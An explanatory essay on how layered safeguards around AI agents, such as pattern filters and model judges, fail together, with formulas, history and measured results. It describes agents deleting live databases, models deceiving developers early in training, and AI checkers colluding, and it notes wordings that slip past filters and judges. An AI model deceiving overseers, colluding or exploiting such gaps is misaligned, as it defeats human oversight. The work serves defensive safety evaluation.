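# Correlated failures among layers of defence and the choice of risk response

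## Layered safeguards and why their failures coincide

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Nuclear power stations, aircraft and hospitals rely on it, and AI developers have adopted it in recent years. Every safeguard fails sometimes, but engineers can often build two or three decent ones and hope that the second catches what the first lets through.

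The value of a second safeguard depends on how often it fails when the first one does. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, fail together one time in a hundred. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together one time in ten, and the second adds nothing. An engineer who knows only the two separate failure rates cannot tell these cases apart.

### An agent with two checks

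An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by proposing one action after another, using tools such as a command line or a database. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that an agent can delete a company's live database or push a password to a public code repository in a single step. Operators therefore put checks between the proposal of an action and its execution.

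Two such checks might be a rule filter and a judge. The filter blocks any action that matches one of a list of text patterns (the filter that Yang tested has 174). The judge is another language model that reads the text of the same action and approves or rejects it. An action runs only if it passes both checks. A standard command for wiping a disk will match a pattern. The same command written in an unusual way may match none, but the judge may still recognise what it would do. Conversely, the judge may approve a long, tidy script containing one destructive line that a pattern would have caught.

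The filter and the judge are each a safeguard, or layer, meaning a measure that should stop a harmful event by itself. Together they form a stack, the set of safeguards against the same event, and harm follows only if all of them miss. A demand is an occasion that calls for the safeguards, here a dangerous action that the agent proposes. Harmless actions are not demands. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of demands it fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share that all the safeguards in the stack fail to stop, and only this rate measures how often harm gets through.

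This count needs a convention for referrals, since many filters and judges can also refer an action to a human reviewer. Yang notes that whether a referral counts as a stop depends on whether there is a reviewer downstream to deal with it. False alarms need a separate count, because harm requires every layer to miss, whereas any single layer can block a harmless action. An extra layer can therefore block useful work even where it adds no protection, which is one reason not to keep adding layers indefinitely.

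Severity is the size of the harm if the whole stack fails, and it has to be estimated separately from the miss rates. The same filter and judge, with the same joint miss rate, might protect both an agent that tidies a folder of test files, where a missed deletion wastes a few minutes of someone's time, and an agent that can alter a hospital's patient records.

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail from one shared cause. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its reviewers of digital reactor controls, defines it in almost the same way and adds that the failing systems are usually identical. The filter and the judge are very different safeguards, but they can still fail from a shared cause because they share an input. Suppose the agent proposes to delete a database called "temp2" that holds live customer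 records. Nothing in the text of the action reveals what the database holds, so the filter finds no matching pattern, the judge classifies the deletion as routine housekeeping, and both approve it. Safeguards can also share other things, such as training data, suppliers and the people who maintain them.

### The arithmetic of two safeguards

The usual argument for layering safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. In Yang's test set, the rule filter missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If the judge is equally likely to miss an action whether or not the filter misses it, the two together should miss 13.4% of 10.5%, or about 1.4%. Yang's measurements support this assumption of independence for some pairs of safeguards and contradict it for others.

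An exact formula covers both kinds of pair. It needs one more quantity, the correlation φ (the Greek letter phi), which is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two safeguards miss the same demands. To compute it, score each safeguard 1 on every demand that it misses and 0 on every demand that it stops, then take the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. A φ of 0 means no linear association. With p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates,

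joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, but it holds for any two yes-or-no variables. For each demand, the product of the two safeguards' scores is 1 only if both miss, so the average of the product is the joint miss rate. That average equals the product of the two average scores plus their covariance. The covariance is φ times the product of the two standard deviations, and a 0/1 score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

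Suppose a filter and a judge each miss 10% of demands. The first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. The table gives the result for 1,000 dangerous actions. The filter alone would let through 100 of them.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Actions that both miss | Filter's misses that the judge stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 | 63 |
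| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the joint miss rate. But as the last column shows, at φ = 0.5 the judge still stops 45 of the 100 actions that the filter misses. More generally, Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard lowers the joint miss rate whenever it stops anything that the first lets through. Correlation shrinks this gain, although only complete overlap removes it. Evidence that two safeguards are correlated is therefore a reason to expect less from the second, but seldom a reason to remove it.

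Correlation between safeguards' failures can be a reason to choose a different safeguard. Suppose the operator could replace the judge with a cruder check that misses 20% of demands, twice as many as the judge, but whose misses are uncorrelated with the filter's. The joint miss rate would be 2%, compared with 5.5% for the filter and judge at φ = 0.5. An operator who compared only the individual miss rates of the judge and the cruder check would choose the judge and end up with the higher joint miss rate.

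Correlation also matters more as safeguards improve. If the filter and the judge each miss only 1% of demands, their joint miss rate would be 0.01% if their misses were independent. At φ = 0.3 the formula gives 0.31%, about thirty times as high. For the pair at 10%, the same φ multiplied the joint miss rate by less than four. As individual miss rates fall, the correlation term comes to account for nearly all of the joint miss rate.

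φ cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal, so Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing it across pairs of safeguards without a correction. Suppose the filter misses 5% of demands and the judge misses 20%, including everything the filter misses. The judge then adds nothing to the filter, yet φ is only 0.46. Someone who mistook that figure for a partial overlap would keep a useless layer. The formula for φ assumes that both safeguards face the same demand in the same form. This holds for the filter and the judge, which receive the same text, but not for a stack where one layer rewrites the text before passing it on.

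A high φ may come from a defect that the two safeguards share or from demands that are hard for any safeguard to recognise, so it does not identify a cause either. Yang notes that difficulty alone can make independently built components fail together.

The more safeguards there are, the more the estimated risk of joint failure depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. Checking the safeguards in pairs is not enough to determine how often they all fail together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of cases and every pair is uncorrelated (φ = 0),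 the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, whereas full independence would make it 0.1%.

### Where the concern came from

The term defence in depth comes from the military. According to the NRC's history page *Defense in Depth*, the French and German armies of the First World War devised a deep system of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy could not break through at the front line. Nuclear engineers had the idea by the 1950s. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published a study of major reactor accidents. The study, as quoted in NRC (2016), argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached".

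That argument relies on the number of lines of defence and leaves open whether one event could breach several of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes how E. P. Epler, a consultant to the commission's advisers on reactor safety, pointed out in February 1969 that a common cause could disable the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. Early that year the commission asked the reactor manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for failures of this type, which engineers then called common-mode failures. In its 1971 design criteria, the commission told applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems. The word "nonrandom" is important because multiplying miss rates accounts for safeguards that fail together by chance, while the commission was worried about safeguards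 that fail together for a reason. This concern still shapes the US rules for digital reactor controls.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of layered defence, comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up and a hazard passes through them all. The holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and from latent conditions, which are weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, builders and managers and can lie dormant for years.

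Reason's account of the Swiss cheese model leaves more room for shared causes than the common reading, which attributes harm to bad luck. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random, with harm following when they align by chance. Reason wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, so a single group of people opened holes in several slices. An understaffed shift can weaken every layer that depends on human attention. When one cause can open holes in several slices, adding another slice helps only if that cause leaves it intact.

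*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) was an early call for several redundant safety strategies in AI. It surveyed the flaws of training on human ratings, then the main method for making language models behave, and concluded that this method was not enough on its own. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles, with aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as the models. Google DeepMind also appeals to it in its plans against misuse, as Dung and Mai note. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, described it as a strategy that developers were adopting and illustrated it with a Swiss cheese diagram running from training to the resilience of wider society.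 More recently, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after a series of incidents and rebuilt the model's safety system around defence in depth.

OpenAI argues for stacking safeguards because each has its own strengths and gaps. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is plausible for some pairs but doubtful for others, such as two judges built on similar language models. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that work with data, lists as an open question whether the layers around such agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

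### Four responses

Suppose the agent's operator learns that the filter and the judge miss many of the same actions. The operator can accept the risk, which means keeping the system as it is and recording who made the decision and why. It can monitor, which means keeping the system while collecting specified evidence, and deciding in advance what finding would change the decision. It can diversify by adding or substituting a safeguard that is unlikely to fail from the same cause, such as a check that looks up what "temp2" contains before anything deletes it. Or it can redesign, which means changing the system so that the demand cannot arise or does less harm (perhaps by removing the agent's permission to delete), or withholding the system until such a change is possible.

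The choice of risk response depends on both how correlated the safeguards' failures are and how severe the harm would be. At φ = 0.5, the example stack lets through 55 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, which an operator whose agent handles only test files might reasonably accept. If a single missed action could destroy records that have no backup, the 10 in 1,000 that get through at φ = 0 may already be too many, even though the safeguards fail independently. A severe harm behind a stack that almost never fails may also call for a weaker response than a moderate harm behind a stack that fails every week.

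## Finding the causes of failure that safeguards share

An operator who finds a φ of 0.5 between the filter and the judge needs to find out why they fail together before deciding what to change. Replacing the judge with another language model will achieve little if the new model misses the same actions for the same reason. An operator can start looking for shared causes before the system has run.

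To find shared causes of failure, the agent's operator lists the safeguards, lists the conditions under which each one is likely to fail, marks the conditions that defeat more than one safeguard, and then looks for parts that the safeguards have in common. Suppose the operator has added a human reviewer, who reads every action that passes the filter and the judge. After the first three steps, the operator might have this table, where "weak" means that a miss is likely.

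| Condition | Rule filter | Judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A destructive command in unusual wording | weak | – | – |
| One destructive line in a long, tidy script | – | weak | weak |
| Harm that depends on what a database holds | weak | weak | weak |
| Hundreds of actions waiting for approval | – | – | weak |

Only harm that depends on the contents of a database gets past all three safeguards, because they all read the same text, which does not show what the database contains. The long script gets past both the judge and the reviewer, so the operator depends entirely on the filter to catch it.

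A table like this contains only the conditions that somebody thought of, and the fourth step can turn up others. For each pair of safeguards, the operator asks whether they share training data, a base model (the general model that a developer adapts for a particular job), a supplier, a specification, tools, staff or a power supply. If one engineer wrote both the filter's patterns and the judge's instructions from the same list of dangerous actions, anything missing from that list may pass both. If both checks run on one server and the agent carries on when it gets no answer, a server crash disables both.

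### Faults, triggers and four places to look

Nuclear engineers have a more systematic version of the fourth step. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on the digital control systems of nuclear plants, starts by separating faults from triggers. A latent fault is an unnoticed defect that does no harm until an event, the trigger, activates it. A common-cause failure requires the same fault in several systems and a trigger that reaches them so close together in time that a second system fails before anyone can repair the first.

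*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. When a number grew too large for the software to handle, the active unit shut itself down, as its designers intended. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and losing both units led to the loss of the rocket.

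A trigger can also be very rare. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and the crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had by then run for more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other failure of this type. A long record without such failures is therefore weak evidence that redundant systems share no fault.

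Wood and colleagues sort the places to look into four classes. The examples in the last column apply them to the agent.

| Class | What it covers | A shared cause for the filter and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The requirements that the system has to satisfy | One incomplete list of dangerous actions |
| Process | How people design, build, install and maintain the system | One engineer who writes both the patterns and the instructions |
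| Product | The finished system and its parts | One server |
| Performance | How the system behaves in use and responds to inputs and outside events | The same text as input |

Faults arise in purpose and process and sit in the product, and triggers act in performance. Wood and colleagues then ask which differences between systems help against each class. They consider seven: design, manufacturer, processing hardware, function, life cycle (broadly, the people and organisations behind each system), program logic, and signal (what each system measures). Most of these reduce faults that arise in design or manufacture. Only differences in function and signal address purpose, because any team that builds from a flawed requirement will reproduce the flaw, whatever technology it uses. In the agent's case, a judge from a new supplier would still work from the incomplete list, whereas a check that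 queries the database would use a different signal.

Wood and colleagues also repeat an NRC warning that a different manufacturer's name is generally not enough to show that equipment is diverse. The same caution applies to buying AI safeguards, because two companies can sell differently named judges derived from the same base model. The taxonomy does not give a diversity score. Wood and colleagues write that nobody has a comprehensive measure of diversity, particularly for software, and they leave open how much is enough.

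### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai did a similar exercise for AI alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training a model so that it does not cause harm. They treated each technique as a layer of defence and asked under which conditions it might fail.

Three of the seven techniques adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the outputs that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI evaluator that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

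The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a human splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

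Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Their seven, under plainer names, are:

- Safety tax: the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers may skip it.
- Capability jump: models become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
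- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate to defeat the check.
- Emergent misalignment: further training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Bad generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

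In the table, × marks a failure mode, – marks its absence and ? marks an unclear case.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
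| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. The last two also have a sixth, collusion, which RLHF avoids only because its feedback comes directly from humans. Since RLHF has no failure mode that the other two lack, adding either of them to it protects against no new failure mode. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared process, since all three refine an already trained model through feedback and assume that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. All three are also cheap to add, so a developer who chooses layers by cost may well end up using all of them.

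On its own, debate looks no better than RLHF, with five failure modes and an uncertain cost, but it combines better with representation engineering. RLHF and representation engineering share two failure modes, early deception and bad generalisation, whereas debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation. Developers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, when a deceptive model might already be able to evade it. Debate, if it works, would expose the deception, because each debater gains by revealing the other's falsehoods. Debate depends on a human who can follow the argument and on debaters who do not collude, and representation engineering needs neither. The combination is still a proposal. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and the results in favour of debate rest on idealised assumptions.

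The table does not fully match the text around it. In their 2025 preprint, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception by, or collusion among, the AIs that work on different subtasks, but in the table they mark it as safe from both. The sentence and the marks are the same in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. Elsewhere in that version, they name only debate and Scientist AI as exempt from early deception, which agrees with the sentence and contradicts the table. If the sentence is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, including early deception, which it would share with representation engineering. That weakens Dung and Mai's case for it, because they recommend it and Scientist AI for having the fewest failure modes.

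Dung and Mai's text and table also differ in two smaller ways. They call a capability jump a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it unclear in the table. Their discussion does not list bad generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, although they mark it in the table and give as a reason that the technique may train a model to deceive more effectively. None of this affects the overlap between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training.

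Dung and Mai assigned every mark by their own judgement, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The marks show shared failure modes, not measured correlations. Suppose two techniques fail only under one shared condition, and fail independently of each other when it holds. If the condition holds on 10% of demands and each technique then fails half the time, each misses 5% of all demands and both miss the same 2.5%, so φ is about 0.47. If the condition holds on 50% of demands and each technique then fails a tenth of the time, each still misses 5%, but both miss the same demand only 0.5% of the time, and φ is about 0.05. The table would have the same marks in both cases. Researchers can use the marks to choose which pairs to test first, but they need data to estimate the size of the correlation.

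### Why separately built safeguards fail together

The two techniques in that example fail together, even if they share no parts, because some demands are harder than others. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a computer runs them all at once and uses the majority output. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently.

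Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing versions separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Their model treats the versions as a random sample from all those that programmers might have written. Let θ be the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on a given demand. θ is near 0 for an easy demand and near 1 for one that most programmers get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee call θ, as a function of the demand, the intensity of coincident errors.

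On any one demand, two independently drawn versions both fail with probability θ × θ, or θ². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all demands. From the definition of variance,

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over demands. E[θ] is the miss rate of a typical version, so E[θ]² is the figure that multiplying miss rates would give. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between demands. It can never be negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

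Suppose 90% of demands are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.55. On average, a version misses 10% of demands. Multiplying two versions' miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 1%, but the actual joint rate is the average of θ², which is 3.25%. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of θ, and it corresponds to a φ of 0.25. In the extreme case, every version fails on certain demands and none fails on the rest, so θ is always 0 or 1. E[θ²] then equals E[θ], and adding a second version doesn't reduce the miss rate.

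The model already assumes that the teams work in complete isolation, so separating them further cannot remove the variance. But the result is an average over pairs of versions, and a particular pair may do better or worse. How much of the correlation between real AI safeguards comes from difficulty has to be measured. If the hardest demands are also the most harmful, even a correct joint miss rate will understate the expected harm.

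Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ₁ for one and θ₂ for the other, and the joint miss rate is

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]·E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative, in which case the two versions fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose half the dangerous actions are commands in unusual wording and half are long scripts. The filter misses 18% of the commands and 2% of the scripts, while the judge misses 2% of the commands and 18% of the scripts. Each safeguard misses 10% overall. If they miss independently within each group, both miss the same action 0.36% of the time, about a third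 of the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give.

The gain depends on whether the methods tend to fail on different problems. Some evidence suggests that changing the programming language can help. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, which found that programs in different languages were more diverse. For example, programmers were more likely to get one common kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. But every version starts from the same requirements, and Ashmore and colleagues point out that N-version programming cannot correct a wrong requirement.

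### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each run produced 241 simple results, such as yes or no. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million more random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

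Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the failures had been independent, and roughly 100 standard deviations above that number. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 tests and one from Irvine on 936. They failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two if their failures had been independent, yet the φ for this pair is only about 0.22.

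Some of the faults were ordinary gaps in knowledge. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. A list of shared defects can therefore overstate or understate how often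 safeguards fail together.

The reply was necessary because the experiment had started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They said that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the rules for isolating the programmers were unclear. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

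Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system's reliability depends on whether programs fail on the same input, regardless of what the faults look like. They also said they could find no test of independence in the published UCLA work. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also cited a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method similar to UCLA's. The group that ran it, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

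Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process leaves fewer shared faults, but neither side had a controlled comparison of processes to settle it. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics supposed. They limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and never said that N-version programming was useless. Their own figures suggest that it helps. Single programs failed on about 700 tests in a million, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also found, in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, clear evidence that diversity brings some gain in reliability, no agreement on how much, and no tenable case for assuming independence.

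Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

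That is a threefold improvement, however, compared with about seventeenfold for the students. A group of three can lose the vote only on a test where at least two programs fail. On such tests, a randomly chosen group lost about 31% of the time in the 2026 experiment and about 3% of the time in 1986. So the agents' programs failed together on fewer tests, but when they did, many more of them tended to fail. Common training data may be part of the reason, since Ron and colleagues list it, along with overlapping model families, among the things their supposedly separate programmers shared.

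Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to passages in the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson used essentially the same document, after an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities, and thought that none of their common faults came from it. The operator of the agent does not have to settle this disagreement, because hard passages and unclear ones can both mislead every safeguard that relies on them. The operator's list of failure conditions should include the kinds of dangerous action that any careful reader of the same text would find hard to recognise, even if the filter, the judge and the reviewer share no parts.

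## Measuring how often safeguards miss the same cases

A list of shared causes shows the operator where safeguards may fail together. To find out how often they do, the operator has to test them all on the same cases:

1. Collect cases with known answers, such as actions that people have labelled dangerous or harmless.
2. Run every safeguard on every dangerous case and record whether it stops the case or misses it.
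3. Count the cases that each safeguard misses and the cases that all of them miss.
4. Multiply the separate miss rates and compare the result with the joint miss rate.

The logs of a running system are often a poor substitute for the second step. If the judge sees only the actions that pass the filter, the logs show how it handles the filter's misses but not how it would have handled the rest, so the operator cannot work out the judge's separate miss rate. Someone also has to label which actions are dangerous. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a method that partly avoids this problem. Two models that both accept a claim and its opposite must share at least one error, so testing them on pairs of opposite claims gives a minimum for their shared error without any labels. This minimum was above zero for most pairs of models.

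Yang ran a rule filter and four judges on 560 actions labelled dangerous. Two of the judges each missed 59 actions (10.5%), and the filter missed 75 (13.4%). The table compares that pair of judges with a pair consisting of the filter and one of those two judges.

| | Two judges | Filter and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 29 | 7 |
| Only the first misses | 30 | 68 |
| Only the second misses | 30 | 52 |
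| Neither misses | 471 | 433 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 6.2 | 7.9 |

The two judges missed 5.2% of the actions together, nearly five times the 1.1% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. When one of them missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time. The filter and the judge missed 1.25% together, slightly less than the predicted 1.4%, and the judge missed only 9% of what the filter missed. The safeguards in the two pairs have similar miss rates individually, but the pair of judges lets through four times as many dangerous actions.

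### The largest value that φ can reach

For the two judges φ is 0.43, and for the filter and the judge it is −0.02. To compare such figures between pairs, the operator needs to know how high φ could have gone. Let p₁ be the smaller of the two miss rates. The joint miss rate cannot exceed p₁, because both safeguards can only miss a case that the better one misses. Putting p₁ in place of the joint miss rate in the formula for two safeguards gives the maximum:

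φ_max = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

The maximum of φ is 1 for the two judges, whose miss rates are equal, and 0.87 for the filter and the judge. Dividing φ by its maximum gives 0 when the safeguards are independent and 1 when the worse safeguard misses everything the better one misses.

φ has a lower limit as well, which *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives along with the upper one. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of cases and never miss the same one have a φ of only −0.11. A value slightly below zero can therefore mean that the safeguards complement each other perfectly. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) shows that φ can reach both 1 and −1 only if each event has a probability of one half, and concludes that it is not a very useful measure for events. Few operators would deploy a safeguard that misses half its cases, so the criticism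 applies to almost every stack. φ is still worth calculating because it fits directly into the formula for the joint miss rate, but it needs its maximum beside it.

### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang prefers a measure that also works for more than two safeguards. It converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each miss a share g of cases, their joint miss rate is gⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

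n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the filter and the judge, g is 0.119 and n is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119), or about 2.1. An n above 2 means that two safeguards miss the same cases less often than independent ones would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a different measure and found that nine model judges were worth about two independent votes.

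The scale does not always start at 1. If the worse safeguard misses everything that the better one misses, the joint miss rate equals the smallest separate rate, and n falls to its floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 for the two judges, 1.06 for the filter and the judge, and 1.30 for safeguards that miss 5% and 20%. The two judges score 1.3, and each catches cases the other misses. Safeguards that miss 5% and 20% could score almost the same even if the second added nothing. Yang therefore also reports a stack's score as a percentage of the way from its floor to full independence, which is 32% for the two judges.

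Neither version measures how accurate the safeguards are. Two safeguards that each miss 90% of dangerous actions, independently of each other, count as two full layers but together still let through 81% of those actions.

### One filter and four judges

Yang's full test set has 1,119 agent actions from three collections. A safeguard should block the 560 harmful ones, while another 379 are harmless and are used to measure false alarms. The other 180 deserve only a warning, and Yang left them out of both counts. The filter's developers had tuned it on the first collection, a benchmark of 300 actions. They also wrote the second, which has 630 actions, and added a rule to the filter whenever a case exposed a gap. The third has 189 held-out actions in areas the filter's rules were not written for, such as cloud access and software supply chains.

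Three of the judges are Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They saw the text of each action but not its human-written description. In 126 of the 560 dangerous cases, that description contained a word that revealed the answer.

Yang scored everything twice, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a stop under lenient scoring and as a miss under strict scoring. The worked pairs above use lenient scoring, and the table gives the strict results.

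| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor | Joint misses in 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 | 27–53 |
| Filter and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 | 7–14 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Filter and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

The four judges together count as fewer layers than the filter paired with any one judge. The correlation is statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairs that include the filter. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three collections. Pairing it with each of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

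A safeguard's miss rate when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang took each possible stack of three judges and counted how many of the stack's misses one more safeguard would stop. The filter stopped between 17 and 28 of them, and a fourth judge stopped between none and 13. Yang then added a set of cloud-security rules to the filter, which cut the filter's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The larger filter stopped the same number of the judges' misses, because the new rules caught only cases that the judges were already stopping. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it still stopped two or three of each stack's misses. The cloud rules are a single example, but an operator who judged them by the filter's own miss rate would have added them even though they did not reduce the stack's misses.

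### What can change the result

The filter missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of the two collections that its developers had used to improve it, but 53% (46 of 87) in the held-out one. A filter that misses 53% of cases lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent. The filter's independence was also harder to detect on the held-out cases, where pairs that included it were worth 1.75 to 2.05 layers but their floors had risen to between 1.54 and 1.73.

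Yang also ran the filter and the three Claude judges on 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team. The filter missed 431 of them. On the scale from the floor to independence, pairs of the filter and a judge were a little under halfway, while pairs of judges were between 11% and 19% of the way. Combining a filter with a judge was still better than combining two judges, but the advantage was much smaller than on the main test set.

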